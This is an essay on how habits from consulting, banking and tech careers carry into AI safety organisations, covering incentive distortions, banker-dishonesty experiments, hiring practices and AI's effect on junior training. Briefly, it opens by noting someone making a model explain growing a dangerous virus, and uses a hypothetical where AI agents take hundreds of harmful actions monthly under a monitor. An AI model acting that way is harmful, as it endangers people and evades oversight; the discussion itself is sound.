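Discretion is sometimes right, though. Someone who finds a way to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus should tell the lab that built the model and very few others. A former trader may find that easier than an academic used to publishing.

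### Engineers and launches

Michael Lynch's account of four years at Google, *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), comes close to illustrating the multitask model. For his first two years he mainly looked after an old data pipeline that often failed without anyone noticing. He fixed dozens of bugs, wrote tests and documented how it worked. But the bug count rose because he was finding more bugs, and recorded failures rose because he had made the program stop when data looked wrong instead of passing the data along.

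Google's promotion committee, whose members didn't know Lynch, turned him down because they couldn't see what difference he had made. He then started asking whether each task would help him get promoted, and skipped those that wouldn't. He avoided maintenance, ignored bugs that didn't threaten his launch, stopped interviewing job applicants and judged new code by whether it could last until he was promoted.

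The next promotion committee thought Lynch had clearly done senior-level work over the past six months, the period when he had been working this way. It still wanted a longer record, and he left. Google may have changed its process since, and many engineers do maintenance without being promoted for it. But Lynch started with good habits and dropped them within months of learning what the committee rewarded.

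Measurement can be even more misleading in safety engineering, because a better monitor finds more problems. Suppose a company's AI agents take 500 harmful actions a month and its monitor catches 20% of them, or 100. After a year of good work, the agents take 300 harmful actions a month and the monitor catches 60%, or 180. Harmful actions have fallen by 40%, but recorded incidents have risen by 80%. An engineer judged on recorded incidents would therefore have an incentive not to improve the monitor.

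Someone used to leaving a project after launch could do harm that doesn't appear in the metrics, for example by neglecting the daily tests that show whether a safety classifier still works.

Technology companies provided a cruder example in 2026, when employees competed to use the most AI. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 colleagues by their use of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process. Fortune (2026) reported that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. Some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce using tokens needlessly for similar reasons.

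Meta had said that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation of its staff that year, so the competition had some connection to careers. Amazon had told employees that token use wouldn't affect their reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. People can apparently chase a visible number at the expense of useful work even when their pay doesn't officially depend on it. An Amazon executive eventually had to ask staff not to use AI for the sake of it, according to Fortune. DORA, a research programme on software development, had also heard of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead.

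### What AI safety employers expect instead

Most AI safety nonprofits have no profits or product launches to count. In interviews in 2026, one person who had moved from a commercial job described looking for an equivalent of revenue figures and finding that the organisation was still working out what to measure. (As with the leader's five strategic bets a year, good feedback may take a long time to arrive.)

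By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a flat salary suits work with important unmeasured tasks. But it works well only if people will do those tasks without a reward, so employers have good reason to care about mission alignment. A funder can also bring back the incentive to favor what is measured. If a fellowship's next grant depends on how many fellows find jobs, its staff may choose applicants who would have found jobs without the fellowship.

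Employers prefer open reasoning and stated probabilities, which make mistakes easier for colleagues to find and unwelcome findings harder to soften. Someone can change "serious" to "notable" without much thought, but would have to explain changing a 20% risk to 5%.

Employers also expect staff to consider cost-effectiveness. 80,000 Hours wants people to compare the value of a result with its cost and with what else the money or time could achieve, both before and after a decision. If a nonprofit spends $60,000 on a workshop for 30 officials, a consulting firm might call it a success because the room was full and the client was pleased. Someone at the nonprofit may ask how many officials did anything differently afterwards. If three did, the workshop cost $20,000 for each of them. They may also ask whether half a year of a researcher's time would have been a better use of the money.

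A consultant who cares deeply about AI risk may still hate circulating a half-finished memo containing a guess they're only 60% sure of, after spending years making sure nobody saw a draft before it was ready.

They will also have less help. Yost could send a sketch of a slide to a team in India, who would turn it into a finished slide. Ian Henry writes software for a small group of experts on Jane Street's options desk, according to Signals and Threads' *All Episodes*. At a ten-person nonprofit, a trader who has worked with such an engineer may have to build a data tool alone or do without it.

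### Do people take a bank's habits with them?

No study appears to have followed bankers or consultants into AI safety to see which habits they kept. The closest evidence comes from experiments on whether bank staff behave differently when thinking about work.

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked 61 about their jobs and the other 67 about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss could earn about $20, and participants knew in advance whether heads or tails would win. No one could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should win about half the time.

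The people asked about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those asked about their jobs reported 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimate that about 26% of them cheated. The difference was small, about two-thirds of an extra win, or $13, per person. Job questions had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries, and questions about banking had none on 222 students.

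Traders, asset managers and others in the bank's core business were more dishonest overall than support staff, but the job questions didn't affect them more strongly. The overall difference could come from the kind of person who takes those jobs, or from habits that last outside work. *Dishonest or professional behavior?* (Stöckl, 2015) argues that the main result has another possible explanation.

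*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment elsewhere and found no significant effect. It tested 620 bankers at a large commercial bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 at a medium-sized one in the Middle East, according to *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019). That is six times as many bankers as in the original experiment, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the different result.

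The choice of banks is a better explanation. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part (Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019)). After the publicity around the first study, banks with something to hide had good reason to refuse. Cohn and colleagues replied that their own bank did trading and investment banking and had been in several prominent legal disputes. They had never claimed that the whole industry was dishonest, and wrote in a summary for the University of Zurich that showing this would take a random sample.

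Together, the studies suggest that some workplaces bring out behaviour that the same people don't show elsewhere. If so, someone who cut corners at a bank might be honest at a nonprofit that expects honesty, but might cut corners again at an AI company with large bonuses and pressure to meet a launch date. Neither study tested how people behave after leaving a job, and answering seven questions about a job is very different from leaving it after ten years. The results also differed between banks, so having worked at one is weak evidence about an applicant's honesty.

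### The habits AI safety organisations could use

The field arguably needs more habits from outside. In the 2026 interviews, one person described joining a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, so they had to track down former staff to find out. Another described researchers who ran operations without any background in it, and whose colleagues had to correct the results. Some researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning the job as they went.

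Consultants and engineers from large companies could help with much of this. 80,000 Hours wants senior staff to bring or establish practices such as delegating well, documenting processes and having people write proposals before meetings. Lynch wrote tests and documentation before he learned that Google wouldn't promote him for them. He also writes that if he had made a $10 million mistake there, he would have had to write up what went wrong, and people would have welcomed the chance to learn from it. A nonprofit whose staff are afraid to admit a failed project could borrow that practice directly.

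Finance has useful habits too. A person who had worked in heavily regulated financial and professional services argued that staff find it easier to challenge risky behaviour early when a company makes its values explicit. They also recommended keeping hiring records that someone else can audit.

The best objection is that process takes time and can slow a small team. Suppose a staff handbook takes 60 hours to write and saves each person ten minutes a week. With 40 staff, it saves more time than it took to write after nine weeks. With six, that takes more than a year, and the handbook may be out of date by then. Former employees of big companies may therefore introduce a good process too early, but organisations that expect to double in size are more likely to introduce it too late. One interviewee who had been training colleagues in management and standard procedures reported a lot of friction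 but thought the potential value was large.

People in AI safety can also misjudge what outsiders are used to. A public-health professional with more than 20 years' experience, most of it in government, wrote that several people had told them former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The professional replied that public-health workers constantly face new problems and have to act with too little information and money. AI safety employers say similar conditions make their own work unusual.

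The comments came up in general conversations and in discussions of specific projects, so it isn't clear whether this person ever lost a job because of them. An employer who concluded from Yost and Lynch that consultants hide bad news and Google engineers neglect maintenance would be making the same mistake. Yost wrote that staying silent was agonizing, and Lynch had spent two years on maintenance before anyone taught him to stop.

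## Why are experienced applicants often rejected?

Competition explains many of the rejections. Nearly all of the 670 people who applied for the job mentioned earlier were going to be rejected, however well the employer chose. But competition doesn't explain why some organisations would rather leave a senior post empty than risk hiring one of these applicants, or why senior operations staff are sometimes rejected at the first stage when they apply for junior jobs. Many of these applicants lack context, and others have it but don't show it in the ways employers look for.

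### The interviews and who did them

Most of the evidence comes from two linked interview studies published in 2026. For the first, two professionals contacted about 20 AI safety organisations, completed seven interviews with six people and received one written reply. They spoke to senior staff who ran operations, finance or hiring, mostly at organisations that work on governance or on bringing people into the field. For the follow-up, they interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had tried to join the field and seven people on the hiring side.

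Both interviewers were trying to enter the field, without pay, and started out thinking that it needed a new fellowship for people like them. They acknowledged this and asked readers to contradict them. Most of the 18 professionals came forward because of the first article, which probably attracted people with bad experiences to report. The follow-up doesn't separate those who had found jobs from those who were still looking. So a problem that seven people describe is probably real, but nobody knows how common it is.

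A separate project suggests the same. The person who counted the 27 searches for senior operations staff at first thought that hardly anyone had the right experience, context and mission alignment. But after about 100 conversations, some 40% of them with people who had more than ten years' experience, they had met dozens who seemed to have all three. Many of these people had either failed at the first stage or reached the last one and been told they weren't a good cultural fit. The employers who rejected them may have judged them differently.

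### From the CV to the work trial

A consultant with twelve years' experience who wants to become head of operations at a 30-person AI safety nonprofit may never hear about the job, because the employer may not advertise it. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (2025), gergo guessed that 30–50% of paid jobs don't go through an open hiring round. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, commented that the share depends heavily on seniority, and estimated that over 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior ones happen without a public advertisement.

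Employers rely on referrals partly because it is hard to describe what they want. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, made this point in the discussion of Marais's *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. He wrote that an advertisement for "highly skilled" people mostly tests applicants' self-confidence. Trusted contacts understand what he means by the phrase, but if he relies on them he doesn't hire anyone from outside his circle.

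If there is an open round, someone reads the consultant's CV for relevant experience and signs of interest in AI risk. Reported times range from 30 seconds to about five minutes per application, so reading 670 applications would take between six and 56 hours. A reader in a hurry will recognise a well-known AI safety fellowship but may not know that an "engagement manager" at McKinsey runs a project team. Three organisations in the follow-up study said they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field. Nine applicants didn't know what employers were looking for, and one had tried describing the same career in several ways to see what worked.

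Employers next use written answers to judge whether an applicant thinks clearly and understands the organisation's work. Outsiders can misunderstand that work without realising it. A former Google employee who offered calls to people laid off from technology companies found that those from trust and safety often thought AI safety meant the kind of work they already did, such as stopping a model from producing offensive images. Even an excellent answer about offensive images would probably not get someone an interview at a nonprofit worried about human extinction.

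Employers also learn less from written answers than they used to, because anyone can now get an AI system to write them. On Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page, a tailored application used to be good evidence of ability, since writing one took effort and abler workers found it easier. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that, before AI writing tools spread, one standard deviation more tailoring raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less. Employers' preference for tailored applications fell sharply once the tools spread. In the paper's model of a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

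*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the website introduced its own AI writing tool, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score on the site and hearing back rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this could favour established workers over newcomers.

Hiring a head of operations is very different from buying a week of programming, so these percentages won't apply. But AI safety employers describe a similar problem. Some had received CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and one recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. When employers can't trust CVs, a referral or a known fellowship counts for more, much as the reputation score did, and our consultant has neither.

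A work test should help the consultant, because the employer no longer has to guess their ability from a CV. Most employers in the first study relied on work tests when hiring for operations jobs. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* reports that a new research team also learned the most about applicants' ability from work tests and references.

A test can also show that an applicant is weaker than their CV suggests. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using their own judgement. This fits the research on people who change employers, since the achievements on a CV were made with the help of the old employer's staff and systems.

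A hiring test can measure the wrong qualities. In *Hiring a couple of lessons*, a recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism gives the example of an employer who tests applicants for an executive assistant job on writing, warmth and knowledge of the community. The employer hires a recent graduate who writes beautifully but turns out to write slowly and lose track of competing priorities. Someone who was excellent with deadlines but wrote slightly clunky emails would have been better.

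The recruiter also warns against demanding excellence where a basic level would do. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would be very good at running operations, and that this is unrelated to how well they write about strategy. An employer that keeps only the top 10% on a strategy essay will keep about two of the 20, while one that removes only the worst third will keep about 13.

Employers want to learn about motivation and judgement in interviews, but they often ask about familiarity with the community. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to assess values but measured which events applicants had attended, which programmes they had joined and which terms they used. Employers can easily mistake unfamiliarity with the community for weak commitment to the mission. Someone may have read about AI risk for ten years and not mention it, because in most industries nobody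 brings up their reading habits in an interview. An applicant who has learned the right vocabulary may also seem more committed than they are.

Interviewers may also know little about the job they are hiring for. The follow-up study contains eight accounts of experienced applicants whose interviewers were still learning how to assess the work. Some of these interviewers were early in their careers or relied heavily on questions written by AI. A 26-year-old researcher, for example, may have trouble telling whether a head of operations has given a good answer about firing someone.

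Finally, some organisations invite one or two finalists to work with the team for several days. This is the best chance to see how the consultant handles disagreement or an unclear request. It is also the hardest stage for someone with a full-time job, small children or a visa to arrange. Some applicants took a week off work for a trial and were then rejected without useful feedback.

Someone who had taught newcomers about AI safety defended not telling applicants why they were rejected. They argued that it is hard to tell a person they are a poor cultural fit without being rude, and that detailed feedback would help the next applicant hide the problem. They also thought it a bad sign if someone failed at the first stage of some searches and the last stage of others, since both quick and careful assessors had turned that person down. However, employers in the first study disagreed about whether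 to put commitment or competence first, so even a good applicant could expect mixed results.

### Does a longer process choose better people?

One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The applicant said other industries would ask for less when filling a more senior job.

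Employers have a reason to add stages. Take the earlier invented search with 500 applicants, of whom three are suitable, and suppose each suitable person has a 90% chance of passing any stage. An ordinary stage lets through half of the unsuitable applicants and a sharper one lets through a quarter. If the stages make their mistakes independently, the results look like this:

| | Four ordinary stages | Eight ordinary stages | Four sharper stages |
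| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable people who pass everything | 2.0 of 3 | 1.3 of 3 | 2.0 of 3 |
| Unsuitable people who pass everything | 31 of 497 | 2 of 497 | 2 of 497 |

With four ordinary stages, the employer would have 33 finalists and little idea which two to choose. Doubling the stages would remove nearly all the unsuitable people but also more than half of the suitable ones. Four better tests would remove as many unsuitable people and lose fewer suitable ones, but the employer would have to know what the job requires.

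The calculation assumes that all suitable people have the same chance of passing each stage. An outsider whom interviewers find hard to assess might have only a 75% chance at each stage, and so a 10% chance of passing all eight. Long processes also lose people who take another job in the meantime.

### How quickly can a newcomer learn enough?

Several employers in the first study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks to do most generalist jobs, whereas the judgement and outside relationships that senior jobs require take years to develop. Their best example was a senior person with no AI safety experience who joined an organisation to manage its relations with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and reportedly had a very large effect on how efficiently the organisation worked.

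A commenter who had run a small field-building group doubted this. They thought newcomers would need a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and suspected that people who say "weeks" have low standards. The commenter wrote that people in the field have very different views of the world, and that it is easy to reduce these to a few bullet points and believe you have understood them, as they had done themselves. The expert who would give up several years of management experience for sound strategic judgement also seems to think that such judgement is harder to find than management experience.

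The two sides may have different kinds of knowledge in mind. gergo lists more than 20 concepts that an applicant might need, along with books, people and the history of the movement. A professional could learn most of the vocabulary in a few weeks. But David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, replied that he cares much less about in-group language than about whether people take AI risk and short timelines seriously. For example, an applicant needs to understand that AI development could speed up suddenly, but doesn't need to know the phrase "takeoff speed". Learning to predict how a particular director would weigh that possibility against a five-year hiring plan takes much longer.

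It also matters whether people learn before or after they are hired. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* calls context the biggest barrier for capable people and recommends its own free course, which takes 30 hours. A new employee could finish it in a week, but a consultant who works 60 hours a week and has two hours free on Sundays would need 15 weeks before applying. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* points out that good senior managers tend to have little free time. Employers that require context in advance will therefore tend to favour people who are less busy or can afford to stop working.

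Nobody appears to have tested who is right. An employer could do so by hiring some managers with context and some without, then asking colleagues to rate their decisions after three months and again after a year. Both sides rely on opinions, and the only other evidence is one very successful hire, which supports "weeks". That makes "weeks" believable for jobs with clear duties, but it is weak evidence about people who will help set strategy.

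### Which jobs need context from the first day?

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior operations and strategy staff who already know the field. These staff may have to stand in for the organisation's leaders, so they need to understand why it makes its decisions. They will work better and be happier in a close team if they share its beliefs. And much of the knowledge they need is unwritten, and busy colleagues don't want to spend time teaching it. How strong these reasons are depends on the job, and the ratings below are a judgement based on each job's duties.

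| Reason | Payroll | Recruiting lead | Chief of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has to understand the organisation's priorities | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Has to share the team's beliefs | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Takes too long to teach | Weak | Strong | Moderate |

Many organisations seem to want excellent knowledge of AI safety even from operations staff, though gergo lists operations among the areas where context matters less. Payroll, for example, has the same deadlines and tax rules whatever the employer thinks about AI.

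The field-builder who doubted "weeks" gave one possible reason. An organisation can hire an accountant who doesn't understand its strategy, but should then expect to limit how far it promotes that person. Hiring them also helps them get other jobs in the field, perhaps ones that don't suit them. This matters more at a ten-person nonprofit, where whoever runs payroll may be planning the annual strategy meeting within months. At a larger organisation, an accountant may be happy to stay in that role.

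A recruiting lead has to distinguish applicants who understand the organisation's purpose from those who have only memorised its website. A recruiter from a bank could manage the interview schedule from the first week, but someone else would have to judge the applicants' answers.

The chief of staff needs context most and may have the best chance to acquire it. Someone who attends most of the director's meetings will hear the reasons for dozens of decisions a month. A director who is willing to explain those decisions could hire an outsider and wait before leaving that person in charge, unless the director needs a substitute within days.

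### Why nonprofit experience may count for more

The person in the first study who had done the most hiring said that nonprofit experience was the strongest sign of a good operations applicant, ahead of AI safety experience and general professional experience. This is one recruiter's opinion and covers only operations jobs, but it is more specific than most of what employers say.

The reason given was that nonprofits have their own rules, funding cycles and routines. Suppose a nonprofit's main grant ends in June and the funder won't decide on a renewal until September. An experienced nonprofit manager would have applied earlier, kept three months' costs in reserve and avoided signing long contracts that spring. A manager from a commercial firm might see steady income and hire two people in May. Commercial firms run short of cash too, but they can often sell more or borrow.

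If the recruiter is right, someone who ran operations at a medical charity could be a better choice than someone more senior from Bain or Google, even if neither knows anything about AI. People from commercial firms would have to learn how grants work as well as learning about AI safety. Grants are much easier to learn about, since the rules are written down and thousands of charities follow them.

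Employers may also value nonprofit experience because people who have already accepted a charity's lower pay and limited support seem less likely to leave. If so, a course on charity accounting wouldn't necessarily help a consultant reassure a recruiter. Other employers value experience at a fast-growing start-up just as highly, so a commercial background needn't count against someone who has helped build a small company.

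### Is a bad hire worse than an empty post?

Many employers think that rejecting a good applicant is a smaller mistake than hiring a bad one. A commenter on *Hiring a couple of lessons* made this point, and the recruiter agreed. But the recruiter had also argued that missing a good applicant matters more when the pool is tiny and the best person would achieve far more than the typical one. AI safety employers say both are true of their senior posts.

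A bad hire can seriously disrupt a small team. Colleagues spend months trying to help and may leave if it doesn't work. gergo adds that funders care about how an organisation treats its staff, so dismissing someone can count against the organisation. Others point out that a job gives people skills and a reputation, which they could later use for something harmful. Several hiring managers had become wary of senior outsiders after one bad experience, although a single case is weak evidence about the next applicant.

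An unfilled post also costs money, though indirectly. Some searches at organisations with fewer than ten staff took up one full-time employee for months. Someone who had worked in heavily regulated financial and professional services wrote that firms there treat bad hires as a normal cost of business and see unfilled posts as the bigger risk.

As a rough example, suppose a good head of operations is worth $20,000 a month more to a nonprofit than their salary. The nonprofit can hire someone now who has a 70% chance of working out, or search for six more months and find someone with a 90% chance. A bad hire leaves after six months, and it takes another six to find a replacement, who then does well. The table shows each option's value over two years, excluding any damage a bad hire does.

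| | Hire now | Wait six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the person works out | $480,000 | $360,000 |
| If not | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Average | $408,000 | $336,000 |

Hiring now is worth $72,000 more than waiting but raises the chance of a bad hire by 20 percentage points, so waiting is better only if a bad hire would do more than $360,000 of damage (72,000 / 0.2). A payroll manager would be unlikely to do that much damage, but a chief of staff could do it quickly by offending the main donor. If the longer search finds nobody better, waiting costs the nonprofit $120,000.

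These figures are invented, but they suggest that employers should be more cautious when filling some jobs than others. Employers who apply a chief of staff's standard to every operations post will leave some posts empty for too long.

Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money and hundreds of strong applicants don't hire more of them. Barnes replied that many applicants lack the right context or skills, and that organisations can't easily manage more staff. Nick pointed to technology companies that hired quickly during the pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect match. Those companies were much larger, though, and could survive more mistakes. Nick also asked why organisations that lack management capacity don't spend more on building it. This is hard to answer when the applicants they reject include experienced managers.

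Some organisations may reject even strong applicants because they aren't ready for a senior hire. One commenter suggested that young founders are often uncomfortable giving real authority to a more experienced person who might disagree with them. They may then reject one finalist after another on cultural fit, or settle for someone too junior to challenge them.

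## Do these jobs still teach what they used to, now that AI does much of the junior work?

These jobs probably teach less than they used to, unless the team makes an effort to teach. For decades, young consultants, bankers and engineers learned by doing basic work and having someone senior correct it, but AI now does much of the basic work.

These jobs may now teach juniors less, while still offering a famous name and a good salary. Alternatively, juniors may be spared the drudgery, meet clients or design systems sooner, and learn to direct AI agents. AI safety organisations also need people who can direct agents, and the hiring managers MATS interviewed expected demand for this skill to grow.

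### Learning by being corrected

A first-year analyst working on the retailer that is losing money spends three days on the rents, concludes that the city-centre shops are the problem and makes a slide about them. The manager notices that the rent total includes two warehouses, and asks whether those shops would still lose money without their share of head-office costs. The analyst redoes the work and asks that question first next time. A junior banker learns similarly from a senior's comments on a valuation, and a junior engineer from a reviewer who won't approve a change until it can handle a full disk.

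Junior staff have to commit to an answer before hearing what is wrong with it. They then see what an experienced person caught that they missed, and after a few hundred rounds they start to catch such problems themselves.

If an AI agent writes the first draft in ten minutes and the junior checks it, the junior can still learn, but only by finding out which mistakes they missed. Here is an invented comparison over two years, or 96 working weeks.

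| | Junior writes the drafts | Junior checks AI drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts per week | 5 | 20 |
| Drafts in two years | 480 | 1,920 |
| Share with a serious mistake | 50% | 10% |
| Mistakes to learn from | 240 | 192 |

If a senior colleague reviews everything afterwards, the junior has almost as many mistakes to learn from as before. But if the senior only glances at the final slides and the junior catches 30% of the mistakes, the junior learns from 58 of them and never hears about the other 134. If the AI improves until only one draft in 50 has a serious mistake, there will be 38 such mistakes in two years, which is better for the client but gives the junior less to learn from. Checking drafts also gives the junior little practice at deciding where to start.

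Consulting firms billed clients for juniors' hours, so clients in effect paid for their training. If a firm now wants an analyst to spend three days on something an AI agent can do in minutes, it has to pay for that time itself, even though most analysts leave within a few years.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

In the best-known experiment on consultants and AI, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues first measured how well 758 BCG consultants worked without help. They then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

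In one assignment, consultants had to come up with a new product and plan its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and had their work rated about 32% higher by graders, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

The researchers designed the other assignment, on brand strategy, so that the AI would get it wrong. The right answer depended on clues that were in the interview notes but not in the spreadsheet. GPT-4 handled the numbers well but missed the clues, and many consultants accepted its answer.

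| Group | Right answer on the brand task |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60% |

Consultants in the lower half of the first test gained more from AI, improving by 31% compared with 11% for the upper half. If a weak consultant would have scored 4 out of 10 and a strong one 6, with AI they would score about 5.2 and 6.7. A manager who looked only at finished work would find it harder to see who needs teaching.

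The experiment measured how people performed with AI. To measure what they learned, the researchers would have had to test them without it some months later. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Current models would probably find the clues in the interview notes. Their mistakes are rarer, and a first-year may be less likely to spot them.

A follow-up looked at how the consultants had used the AI. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants. The task and model match the earlier ones, so these are probably the same people. (If they were split evenly between the two AI groups, the gap between 70.6% and 60% is about 1.7 standard errors and could be luck. The gap between having AI and not having it is much too large for that.)

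About 60% of the consultants, whom the researchers call cyborgs, went back and forth with the AI at every step. They got better at using it, but its replies sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer, and MIT Sloan reports that they learned little about the business problem. Another 14%, the centaurs, used AI for selected parts and kept control of the analysis. They were right most often and deepened their expertise. The remaining 27% gave the AI the whole task, accepted the result with few changes, and gained neither AI skills nor business expertise.

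Only about 34 people were centaurs, and nobody assigned them to work that way, so they may have been more careful to begin with. One task is also weak evidence about what happens over two years in a job. But more than a quarter of these consultants delegated all of their work even though they knew someone would evaluate it, and a tired analyst working late will be at least as tempted to do the same.

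### Consulting firms

In *AI Is Changing the Structure of Consulting Firms*, Duncan, Anderson and Saviano (2025) describe the traditional firm as a pyramid, with many juniors doing research and analysis for a few senior people. They argue that AI can now do most of the juniors' work faster and more cheaply, and often better. McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, had cut the time spent on research and synthesis by around 30%, and BCG had a tool that makes slides in minutes.

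Duncan and Anderson, who run a consulting firm built around AI, expect an "obelisk" with smaller teams and fewer layers to replace the pyramid. A junior would become an "AI facilitator" who designs and improves the AI's workflows. Duncan and Anderson call this a new kind of apprenticeship. They have a stake in this prediction, and they acknowledge that long-term evidence is still to come. They also expect big firms to resist, because large junior teams have been very profitable.

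Some people who have done the job are gloomier. In The Guardian's *We are witnessing the slow death of the prestige career* (2026), a former consultant recalls a first-year analyst who asked her for help. Normally they would have worked through the problem together, but he asked her to send him the prompts instead, and his work then looked far better than his experience would suggest. According to the article, entry-level work has essentially become fact-checking. It is an opinion piece that draws on a handful of former consultants, and it may describe the worst teams.

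It also says AI has made it unnecessary to learn how to devise a framework or write a work plan. Those are among the skills consultants use most directly in AI safety operations jobs. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a similar worry among 70 senior executives in several industries. The executives rated understanding and framing problems as the most important skill for their companies, and thought it was at high risk of being lost. Slower development of junior staff came up in 53% of the answers. These are executives' impressions, collected by BCG, which sells advice on the subject.

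Reports on junior hiring are mixed. PwC's US chief says the firm is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Its UK chief expects the hiring of young people in professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). Capgemini has increased its US university hiring tenfold, though possibly from a small base (Lorica, 2026, *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold*).

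Neither company is mainly a strategy firm like McKinsey. McKinsey now tests campus applicants on working with AI, and leading consulting firms have frozen graduates' starting pay, according to *AI重塑咨询* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Macintyre, in The Observer, points out that consulting firms have also suffered from lower government spending and damage to their reputations. The number of graduate places is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect.

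In consulting, the pessimistic view fits better so far. People who have worked as analysts report lost practice, while the claim that apprenticeships will improve is mostly a prediction by people who run firms.

### Banks and trading firms

Banks are cutting their classes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds, according to Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm. He told Bloomberg that banks also find about 62% of their AI talent in those classes, and that "banking is an apprenticeship business" where senior judgement can't be hired from elsewhere (Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026)).

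The phrase "as much as" refers to the deepest cuts, and other reports are milder. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) describes hiring freezes in some areas. According to *全球大行正“达成共识* (董), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Bank of America planned to take 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 new full-time staff in June while keeping its total headcount flat. Davies wrote in *Morning Coffee*, a column for people in finance, that graduate hiring across the industry as a whole still hadn't fallen by November.

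Banks have told juniors that AI will take the dull work and leave them the client work. Davies doubts it, because there is only so much client contact to share and senior bankers are slow to let newcomers speak. If a bank has 90 spare seats a month at client meetings, a class of 90 analysts gets one seat each, however much work AI does for them. If the bank cuts the class to 30, each analyst could get three. The banks' prediction may therefore be right for the few analysts still hired at the banks that cut their classes most.

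A Goldman Sachs executive expects new staff to manage a "virtual army" of AI as soon as they start (Hale (2026), in *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*). That would be good practice at giving clear instructions and checking the results, but it wouldn't prepare them well for a chief operating officer's harder conversations, such as telling an employee that they aren't getting promoted.

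Employers also expect more from the juniors they hire. Adams (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, cites a PwC analysis of 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the US. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills normally associated with senior staff, such as leadership, though employers may require these skills without teaching them. PwC calls this demand for senior skills "seniorization", and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization’*, describes the result as a job that young workers can't get.

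The evidence on banks is mixed. Analysts may learn to supervise AI early, but those who never build a forecast themselves could miss mistakes a nonprofit needs them to catch, such as counting a donation meant for one project as money for salaries.

These figures don't cover quantitative trading firms, which were still competing hard for mathematicians in October 2026. The optimistic reading seems more plausible there because traders get so much feedback from the market. Even if an agent writes the code for a strategy, the junior can often see within weeks whether the strategy makes money.

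AI does make it easier to mistake luck for a real pattern, though. A junior could have an agent test 1,000 trading rules in an afternoon. Even if every rule is no better than a coin flip, the best will probably be right in about 58% of 400 past cases. Juniors who understand why can do much more research than before, but those who don't will bring their boss more useless rules that look convincing. This judgement about trading firms is based on how the work is organised, so evidence on what their juniors learn could overturn it.

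### Technology companies

Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs* (2026) cites a British Standards Institution poll of 850 business leaders in seven countries, 39% of whom had already cut entry-level roles because of AI. But it also reports that Reddit's chief executive promised to "go heavy" on new graduates, IBM planned a substantial increase in entry-level hiring, and Dropbox, Cloudflare and LinkedIn signalled that they would expand internships or graduate programmes. These are plans, and none of the five companies is Google, Amazon or Meta.

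Small fixes used to be a safe way for new engineers to learn a large system. An agent can now make many of them, so a junior engineer may start with a whole feature or a design document, which is closer to the work a lab's safety team needs. But senior engineers are better at noticing when an agent's code is badly designed, and they learned this partly by making small fixes.

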